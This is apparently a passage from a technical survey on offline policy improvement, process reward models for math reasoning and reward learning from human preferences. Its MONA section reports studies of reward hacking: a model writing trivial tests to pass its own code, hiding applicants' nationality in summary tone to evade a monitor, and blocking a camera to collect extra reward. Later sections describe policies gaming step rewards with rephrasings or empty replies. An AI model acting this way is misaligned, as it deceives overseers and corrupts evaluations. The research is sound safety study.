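Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ask whether several small steps are better than one large step. Their method trains a chain of policies. The first stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to the policy before it, and only the last is used. A number T sets the total movement allowed, and in a chain of four, each policy gets a quarter of it.

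They tested this on nine D4RL tasks, with four training runs per setting.

| Total movement allowed (T) | One step, mean score | Four steps, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the middle row, four steps do much better than one, partly because the single step fails at settings that are too large for it. At small settings, the two are close. The clearest benefit of four steps is that an engineer can choose T less carefully.

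The reason for the benefit is less clear. In another test, each later policy stayed close to the first policy instead of the one just before it. The original chain averaged 0.73 points lower than this variant, doing better on some tasks and worse on others. With a different method of estimating values, longer chains collapsed on two expert datasets where one version of the single step still did well.

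These extra steps also differ from policy iteration, because the later policies never change the value estimate. In the clinic, if A's score stays at 0.30 and B's at 0.50, every further step moves toward B. To find A, the program has to evaluate the policy that adjusts the dose.

### Using an overseer's forecast on purpose

The limit that Q^β puts on a new policy can be a safeguard as well as a drawback. If a program is rewarded only for actions that look good given what someone else expects to happen next, it gains little from learning elaborate plans that this person would not understand.

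Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this idea against reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. They are concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses each action to maximize

r_now + r_approval

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores rewards from later steps, so the program gains nothing by setting up a trick to complete later.

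If the forecast equals the value of the overseer's own policy, this is exactly one greedy step. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the overseer's. The drawback is the same as in the clinic. An overseer who expects doctors to adjust 25% of doses will prefer B, so the program will choose B even if it would always have adjusted the dose itself. It would choose A if the overseer correctly forecast the best possible follow-up.

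Three experiments compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over the whole task. Both used the same rewards at each step.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than with the myopic method, but its code did worse on separate, thorough tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

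In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the rigged data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances of an English teacher more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. Swapping the nationalities sharply lowered this model's score but not that of the myopically trained model, which scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

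Ignoring the reward from the later decision prevented the hack, and the monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in the tone.

The third experiment used a simple grid where a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long planning horizon, the program blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward for both. The myopic program pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the forecast, the program needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the program performed well at some intermediate horizons without blocking the camera.

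A longer horizon isn't always more effective, though. In a small example from the paper, a program that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better second step leads to a large loss at the third.

A fourth experiment, with two programs bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the programs to collude, but the programs never colluded stably, so there was no hack for the myopic method to prevent.

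### Forecasts and measured outcomes

The approval must come from what the overseer expects to happen, not from what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model complete each application and used the result of its decision as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned the hack again, writing summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, which used the hidden nationality without any further training.

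This matters for scores learned from records because Q^β is also an average of measured outcomes. Suppose some recorded clinicians wrote misleadingly cheerful notes, and the colleagues who read them then recorded more recoveries. Q^β will score cheerful notes highly, even though an overseer asked to forecast their usefulness might see no value in them. An inherited estimate can therefore limit a program as much as an overseer's forecast without giving the same protection. The same restriction rules out several automatic ways of producing step-by-step rewards for language models.

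The overseer can forecast an action's usefulness by assuming that the program, rather than the overseer, will continue the task, but without watching what the program does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the best choice. In the clinic, an overseer who knows that the program always adjusts doses could approve A. This recovers more of the lost performance, and the program still gains only from plans whose value the overseer can recognize. Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows still more plans but can bring the hack back. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and raise the approval without explaining why.

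The method does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It could also flatter or mislead the overseer to get a better forecast. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable model. The method also does not remove bad habits the model had before this training.

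Farquhar and colleagues see the method as an option for systems more capable than those of early 2025, where an undetected hack could do more damage than the lost performance. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose hacks they thought developers could mostly detect and correct. Giving up performance seems reasonable when the measured reward is untrustworthy. In the two-drug clinic, where a recovery is easy to verify, the method would result in 40 fewer recoveries per 100 patients and add very little protection.

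## Step-by-step rewards for language-model reasoning

Farquhar and colleagues' method needs an overseer who forecasts how useful each step will be. Developers of language models for mathematics also want a score for every step, because checking the final answer doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. They train a process reward model to supply these scores, then use it to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search, or as a reward in training. The process reward model learns from solutions with a label on every step. Human experts can write the labels but are expensive, so many developers derive them from measured outcomes, which depend on the model that finished the solutions.

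### Finishing a solution many times

To label a step automatically, a developer cuts a solution off right after that step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times. The label is the share of these completions (also called rollouts) that reach the right answer:

label = K / N

A reasoning step can be labeled by sampling N completions from it and computing K/N, where K is the number that end in the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this with eight completions per step. If the state is the problem plus the earlier steps, and the action is the new step, the label is a Monte Carlo estimate of Q^β, where β is the model that writes the completions.

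Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not multiples of 3. The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and the multiples of 3 add up to 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) = 3 × 561 = 1,683, so the answer is 3,367. One solution correctly gives the sum in brackets as 561, and another wrongly gives 551. Two completers might produce these labels, though the figures are invented.

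| Step | Strong completer | Weak completer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (561) | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Wrong (551) | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0/8 = 0.00 |

The strong completer usually corrects the slip and reaches 3,367. The weak one usually makes a mistake later, even after the right step. The wrong step therefore gets a label of 0.75 from the strong completer, and the right step gets 0.125 from the weak one. Each label is a fair estimate of how often that completer succeeds from that step, but neither measures how often a third model would.

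Developers often convert the fraction into a yes-or-no label. The Qwen team counted a step as correct if at least one of the eight completions succeeded, and found that stricter thresholds gave worse reward models. This lenient rule reduces how often correct steps are marked wrong because the completer is weak, but a completer that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail all eight times in 43% of cases. The rule also makes rescues more harmful, because a wrong step counts as correct if a strong completer repairs it even once.

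Whether the 0.75 is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and should not vary with the model that continues it. On that view 0.75 is wrong, though it is right as a forecast for the strong completer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term "process reward model" for models that produce either kind of score.

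### Finding errors and choosing answers

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from completions, from human experts and from a judge, a larger language model that checked every step of each solution. They then tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. In a second test, the reward model chose the best of eight solutions to each problem, all written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The score is the share of chosen answers that were right, averaged over seven sets of problems.

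| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing the best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd, an older dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the last column, though.

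The three scores are within one point of each other, and all are below the 66.2% from a simple majority vote among the eight answers. The Math-Shepherd model, which also learned from completions, came last on both tests.

The differences in finding errors are much larger, and they depend on how hard the problems are. On school-level problems, the Qwen team's completion labels gave the best result, an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels. On the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, completion labels gave an F1 of 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels. The model trained on completion labels accepted 54% of the correct solutions to these problems, while the one trained on human labels accepted 86%. A completer that often fails on hard problems even after correct steps would produce this pattern.

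The two tests disagree because the answer-selection test counts only whether the chosen answer is right, and language models often reach a right answer through wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found many such cases, especially on harder problems. A reward model that detects the wrong step will give the solution a lower score and may select a wrong answer instead, which lowers its own score on the test. On the ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and the model trained on human labels in 38.2%.

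Completion labels also push a reward model toward checking answers. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the final score estimates the probability that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues got the best choices from models trained on these labels by using only the last score, while multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But if a completer has a 50% chance of success after each of three steps, each score estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, so their product, 0.125, is not a useful estimate.

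To fix this, the team kept only solutions where the judge and the completions agreed on the location of the first error. When the judge is right, this removes solutions where completions reached the correct answer from a wrong step or failed to reach it from a right one. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained. A model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion labels. The filtering hardly changed how well the model chose among eight answers.

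The released models were trained on 1.5 million samples, filtered from 3 million. The smaller model reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose right answers 67.6% of the time, finally beating majority voting. The judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, so the reward model did more than copy it. The improvement can't all be due to filtering, since the final dataset was more than four times as large as the one in the earlier filtering test.

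### Choosing the completer on purpose

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take the opposite view of the completer, which they call the prover. They care about reaching right answers, and they point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They consider a score that depends on a completer useful if the developer chooses the completer well.

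They reward the change in the prover's success rate instead of the rate itself. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, give a good illustration. One step raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%, and another lowers it from 60% to 55%. A score based on the chance after the step favors the harmful one. Setlur and colleagues' score is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of A^μ, the change in the prover's success rate. Q^π keeps the score tied to the results of the policy itself.

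The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, the second term changes only the size of the training update, because standard methods already use the policy's own advantages. A very weak prover fails after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. One way to adjust the strength is to let the policy itself try K times and count a success if any attempt is right:

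Q^μ = 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K

Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one.

| Attempts (K) | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a small Gemma model from Google, four attempts worked better than two or 32. Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variation in A^μ among the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. A prover weaker than the policy can produce high variation without strong disagreement. For the largest Gemma model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped more than the 27-billion one.

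On a standard set of competition problems, searching with these scores was over 8% more accurate than sampling full solutions and choosing among them with an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished solution. The search was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient according to the paper's summary, although one results section gives 5 to 10 times. In reinforcement learning, training with the prover's scores raised accuracy by about 7% over outcome rewards alone and matched their accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic process rewards had added only 1 to 2%. When the researchers instead rewarded the raw success rate of a strong prover, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. Like the idle check-ups after drug B, each rephrasing earned a high score because a strong prover still succeeds afterward.

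The condition about disagreement matters because each step gets only its own advantage, so the differences don't cancel as they would if the advantages were summed over the whole solution. In the two-drug clinic, let the recorded doctors be the prover, and suppose the program already adjusts every dose. Drug A then scores 0.9 − 0.1α and drug B scores 0.5 + 0.1α, so A scores higher as long as α is below 2. If the program instead follows up as rarely as the doctors do, B scores higher whatever α is. The program must therefore learn to follow up before it can discover the value of A. The prover helps it learn to follow up, because it gives a positive advantage to adjusting the dose.

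### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on the human-labeled dataset, so it inherited nothing from a completer. Using it as a reward still worked poorly at first, which they attribute to the standard practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores.

Suppose a response has three planning steps that score 0.9 each, then two wrong solution steps that score −0.8 and −0.5. The scores sum to 1.4 from the first step onward, but to −1.3 from the first wrong step onward. Training on these sums makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen when their model learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 steps, and by training step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests,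 compared with 39.5% before any training.

The alternative assigns the lowest score in the response to every step up to the worst one, and zero to later steps. In the example, the first four steps each get −0.8, so planning that leads to a wrong solution no longer earns credit. Adding steps alone also can't increase a response's reward. The table shows the average scores for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at the best checkpoint of each run.

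| Reward | Average on five tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 |
| Final-answer check only | 48.3 |
| Process rewards only, lowest score | 49.3 |
| Process rewards, plus answer checks for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with process rewards also took about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy as training with answer checks. Almost all of the lead in the bottom row comes from one competition test, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, so the lead is less impressive than it looks.

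Taking the lowest score delayed the reward hacking but did not end it. With process rewards alone, the model began to give empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." at around step 270. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step without taking into account that nothing follows it. Taking the minimum also rewards stopping early. A response with three planning steps and no solution has a lowest score of 0.9, compared with −0.8 for a genuine but wrong attempt. Checking some final answers against the truth removes this reward for stopping early, and the run that checked a tenth of the answers stayed stable.

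Taking the minimum step score works better when the scores measure correctness than when they come from completions. Suppose a solution includes a correct but difficult step from which the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. Even if the new policy goes on to solve the problem, the whole solution scores only 0.1 because the completer usually fails from that step.

### Correcting the labels

Errors in step scores matter more in training than in a ranking. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The ideal policy then multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the step's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, scoring a wrong step 0.2 too high makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

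Some of the error is sampling noise. With eight completions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains on the count, such as four successes out of eight, and learns how reliable each score is. This accounts for the noise from having few completions, but a perfectly reliable estimate would still depend on which completer was used.

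*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the effect of the completer's overall strength from the label. It divides the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. If a strong completer goes from 80% to 60% and a weak one from 20% to 15%, both give the step 0.75. The correction assumes that the two completers' success rates move in proportion, so it can't correct for a strong completer being especially good at repairing one kind of mistake. Ding and colleagues also found that completers tend to place the first error slightly too late, because they can still repair it for a step or two, so they use the adjusted fractions only near the apparent error and yes-or-no labels elsewhere.

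With 197,000 samples, their model reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. It was much worse at recognizing correct solutions to olympiad problems, accepting 48% of them, compared with 87% for the human-labeled model. Its average was still higher because it caught more errors on other problems.

Xie and colleagues use a judge to detect rescues. It reads each successful completion and looks for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being labeled. If it finds one, that completion counts as a failure for the labeled step. They then train a reward model, replace labels that differ sharply from its scores, and train again. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The second stage relies on the reward model's scores being right more often than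 the labels they replace, which is more plausible once the judge has removed many of the wrong labels.

Their comparison with human labels also shows that using a stronger completer does not solve the problem. Raw labels from a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.70, while those from a general model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.55.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid completions altogether. They measure how a step changes a language model's probabilities for the right answer A and for several wrong answers B:

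score = change in log P(A) − average change in log P(B)

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of every wrong one, the score is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. Labeling this way took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than labeling with completions. The resulting reward model scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of detailed error detection, compared with 38.8 for one trained on ordinary completion labels and 49.6 for one trained on Setlur and colleagues' combination of policy and prover. The method removes the completer but still depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, so a right step that this model can't connect to the answer will get a low score.

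Xiong and colleagues, at Meta, keep the completion labels but change the model that learns from them. Their judge writes an analysis of a step before giving its verdict, and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. They call this training online because the judge learns from verdicts it has just produced. The labels still reflect the policy that wrote the completions, including those that reward progress between steps rather than the absolute chance of success. They report that the judge detects errors better than earlier methods and improves results when it guides a search or selects training data. These tests don't isolate what happens when a different model continues the solution.

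### When another model continues

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the inherited error from ordinary prediction error. If β is the completer, π the model that will actually continue and r the reward model's score, then

r − Q^π = (r − Q^β) + (Q^β − Q^π)

More data and better training can shrink only the first bracket.

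The total error was measured on problems that combine text and pictures. A weak model with 2 billion parameters continued each partial solution 16 times, and its success rate was compared with the reward model's score. The scores were too high on average on familiar problems, and by a wider margin on a harder set that the reward model had not trained on. That wider margin probably includes error from both bracketed terms.

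Their correction trains several reward models, gives more weight to those that fit held-out labels well, and then shifts weight toward those with lower scores. This improved accuracy in their tests. But all the reward models learn from the same completer, so disagreement among them mostly measures uncertainty about that completer, not how far the new policy differs from it. The shift also always lowers the scores, which would increase the error for a policy stronger than the completer, because its scores are already too low.

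Several label-cleaning studies tested their reward models on a policy other than the main labeler, but mostly by choosing among finished solutions. Xie and colleagues labeled with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and chose among eight answers from a general 14-billion-parameter one. The reward model trained on raw labels chose right answers 71.5% of the time, worse than the 72.7% from taking the policy's single most likely answer. After both corrections it reached 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote. Ding and colleagues' first dataset came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the resulting reward model slightly beat majority voting on answers from a 7-billion-parameter one, 69.1% against 68.7%. Lee and colleagues also used different models for labeling and answering. These results are useful, but they don't measure how well another model can continue a partial solution. Qiao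 and colleagues' test does have another model continue from the middle, which is much closer to what happens in search or training.

Pan, Liang and Lin note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the policy also moves further during training from the text the reward model was trained on. Setlur and colleagues ran one test of this by keeping their provers fixed throughout reinforcement learning. The policy outperformed the provers within a few updates, yet the provers' scores kept improving it. This is good evidence that an outdated prover can still be useful when the policy's own results are part of the reward. It doesn't show that the prover's success rates remained accurate for the new policy, and Setlur and colleagues expected updating the prover to help more.

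*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) updates the estimates instead. Its program plays ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science tasks, and uses a model of the game to estimate the current policy's chance of success after each possible action. The paper compares a model that keeps learning with one that stays fixed, testing each on the situations its own policy reaches. The updates kept the predictions accurate as the policy improved. Updating requires fresh experience throughout training, which is easy to get in a game and harder to get when each attempt is a long solution.

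Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V₀*, avoid constantly retraining the value model by giving it, along with each new problem, a list of earlier problems and whether the policy solved each one. They followed three language models through reinforcement learning and used AUC to measure how well the predictions separated problems the policy would solve from those it would not. In the first pass through the training problems, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary value model trained alongside the policy. Over all of training, the gap was smaller, and for one of the three models it nearly vanished.

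A value model of this kind can take a shortcut by predicting success on every problem when the policy's record looks strong and failure when it looks weak. The researchers countered this by also training the model to rank problems for the same policy. So far it scores only whole problems, before the policy has written anything. To score a step in the middle of a solution, it would have to predict from the policy's record whether that policy can repair a particular mistake, and policies that solve the same share of problems may differ widely in their ability to do so.

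## Reward models learned from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots and robots on people's judgments of unfinished behavior. The resulting rewards can depend on what the rater expects to happen next, which nobody records. By contrast, when a completer finishes a solution, developers can check which model wrote the later steps.

In the usual method, a person sees two short stretches of behavior, called segments, and says which is better. A segment might be a few moves by a robot or a single reply from a chatbot. Engineers then fit a reward function r̂ to many such choices with the formula

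P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(Σ r̂ over segment 1 − Σ r̂ over segment 2)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. Equal sums give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The sum of the rewards inside a segment is its partial return. The formula assumes that people compare partial returns and ignore everything after the segments end. Suppose raters in the two-drug clinic compare two records that stop right after the first prescription, one for drug A and one for drug B. Neither patient has recovered yet, so both partial returns are 0 and the formula predicts an even split. But a rater will probably consider which patient is more likely to recover, and for drug A that depends on the follow-up. A rater who expects doctors to adjust a quarter of the doses will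 favor B, and one who expects them to adjust every dose will favor A. In both cases, the formula attributes the preference to the prescription itself.

### Judging by regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two cars. One is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. The other scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because its crash comes after the segment ends, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

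They propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret(segment) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy, so regret is the sum of the optimal advantages A* with the sign reversed. If every action has one certain result, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

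regret(segment) = V*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

The person then assumes that every action after the segment will be optimal. In the clinic, prescribing B has a regret of 0.4 and prescribing A has none.

To test this on people, Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two with each move, depending on the road. The researchers taught the players these point values, let them practice, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They dropped players who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

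Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. The average loss, −log P(actual choice), was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses mean the person's choice typically got a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so both formulas leave much unexplained. In a second test, which held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer the segment that brought the vehicle to a better position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people look ahead, but weaker evidence that they imagine perfect play, particularly since the researchers designed the game to make the best route hard to find.

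The choice of formula also affected the rewards that the researchers learned from these preferences. The regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, and both formulas always did when the sets were large. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return formula's results, and without that batch, that formula produced worse driving than random moves.

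### Judging by a personal forecast

Regret assumes that the person knows how the environment works and what the best policy would do. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. In their account, people compare the bootstrapped return,

Σ r over the segment + V(end)

where V is whatever the person believes will follow, right or wrong.

In one example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person believes that a robot leaving on the left comes back in on the right, close to the treasure, and therefore prefers a segment in which it moves left. If the belief is false and an engineer interprets the choice as based on regret, a program given the real grid will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. The bootstrapped formula represents the belief separately, with the treasure in r and the supposed shortcut in V.

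Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must describe what the person wants. Second, the person's choices must fit one consistent set of beliefs about how the future unfolds. These beliefs can be wrong, but they must imply that the starting point eventually stops mattering. Under these conditions, if a pair of functions r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between segments, r expresses the person's goals.

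### When the advantage serves as the reward

Many engineers still fit the partial-return formula to the preferences of people who look ahead. If those people judge by regret, the engineers learn A*, because the regret formula is the partial-return formula with A* in place of r. Using the exact A* as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, as an earlier section described. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also studies the effects of errors in the learned advantage.

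The most troublesome error is a constant added to every learned value. Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and finishes when it arrives. Driving one cell away from the destination and back wastes two moves. The move away has an advantage of −2 and the move back 0, so the loop totals −2. If every learned value is 1.5 too high, the loop totals +1, and a program that maximizes the total will drive back and forth forever. Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal the error, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

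A shift in the other direction makes every loop negative, so the program will finish even when the best policy would keep going. To see whether loops explain failures in practice, the researchers ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grids. They compared a program that maximized total learned advantage with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

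One remedy is to extend segments past the end of the task with steps that earn no reward. Comparisons with these steps help set the zero point. In the tests, they moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of 0, but not all the way. Directly choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because a constant shift doesn't change which action scores highest.

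### When the value serves as the reward

Marklund and colleagues find a much worse result for value than the advantage paper does for advantage. Their example has three states, and the aim is to maximize average reward per step. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds one time in 15 and reaches a stepping stone. From there it can move on to the goal or stay. The goal always leads back to the common state. A state's value here is the total reward an agent expects above or below the long-run average, and the table sets it to 0 for the common state.

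| State | True reward | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy always moves on. One round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step.

Suppose raters compare single steps that begin in the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so only the value of the next state affects their choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that fitting the partial-return formula to enough of these choices produces a reward equal to V* plus a constant.

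With V* as its reward, a program that stays on the stepping stone gets 16.8 at every step. A program that moves on gets (16.8 + 18.9) / 17, or about 2.1 per step. A program that maximizes this reward therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

With these numbers, the program gets stuck when V* makes up as little as about 13% of the learned reward and the true reward makes up the rest. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of V*, however small, has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

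The danger is greatest when an agent can't collect the real reward often but can easily stay somewhere promising. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained programs on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from comparisons of professional sessions. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good early step, so the therapist might repeat that exercise forever, because curing the patient would end the sessions. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

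### Why the two results differ

An action's advantage is measured relative to the agent's position before the action. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1, which is 2.12 below the best policy's average, and leaves the agent no better placed. Staying therefore has an advantage of −2.12 at every step, while moving on has an advantage of 0. The value includes credit for the promising position again at every step, so staying looks better than any other action.

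If two segments start in the same state and every action has one certain result, a person who judges by regret and a person who judges by bootstrapped return with V* will always make the same choice, because V*(start) cancels from the comparison. The learned reward then depends partly on the kind of function the engineer fits. Marklund and colleagues fit a reward that depends only on the state, so it can only become V*. A reward that depends on both state and action can represent the advantage, but comparisons from a shared start don't determine its overall level in each state.

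Comparisons between segments with different starting states determine that level, and the result depends on how people judge the segments. People's preferences reflect A* if they adjust for how good or bad the starting state was. If they consider only the rewards and the final state, their preferences reflect r + V*(end), which is Q* for a single step. Summing Q-values over many steps is the mistake that favored idle check-ups in the two-drug clinic.

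### Imagining a mediocre continuation

Both results assume that the rater imagines the best possible continuation, but the result for the advantage doesn't need this assumption. The performance difference lemma, which made the total of A^β a safe reward in the two-drug clinic, holds for the advantage under any policy, and Marklund and Van Roy apply it to human choices. A program can therefore still learn to choose drug A from raters who expect the old doctors to do the follow-up, as long as the learned advantages are exact, the raters understand the environment, and the program maximizes the total advantage over the whole course.

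When raters judge by value, imagining a mediocre continuation usually doesn't help. If the raters in the three-state example imagine an agent that leaves the stepping stone only half the time, the stepping stone has a value of 15 and the goal 19, so staying still yields 15 per step, against 2 for moving on. The program gets stuck as long as the imagined agent moves on at least 6% of the time. Below that rate, the raters value the stepping stone so little that the program follows the best policy.

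### Chatbots trained one reply at a time

Developers often train chatbots to maximize the score of each reply separately, ignoring all later turns of the conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences* notes that the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, another chatbot, gave no reason for this choice, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a true reward. But if the score is the optimal advantage, A*, choosing the highest-scoring reply at every turn is the best policy, which may help explain why the method has worked so well.

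This explanation depends on raters expecting excellent replies later. Suppose a chatbot receives a vague request. Answering immediately satisfies 50% of users. Asking what they mean satisfies 90% if the chatbot then uses the clarification well, and 10% if it doesn't. These are the same numbers as for drugs B and A, respectively. A rater who has seen many chatbots waste clarifications, and expects a good follow-up only a quarter of the time, will prefer the immediate reply. A chatbot that maximizes the score such raters give each reply will never ask, even if it would have used the clarification perfectly.

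Scoring the whole conversation by its total advantage would correct this, but it requires training over several turns. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely built multi-turn preferences into training. Raters who compared complete conversations would also have to guess less about the future.

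### Reward models that lose accuracy as the policy changes

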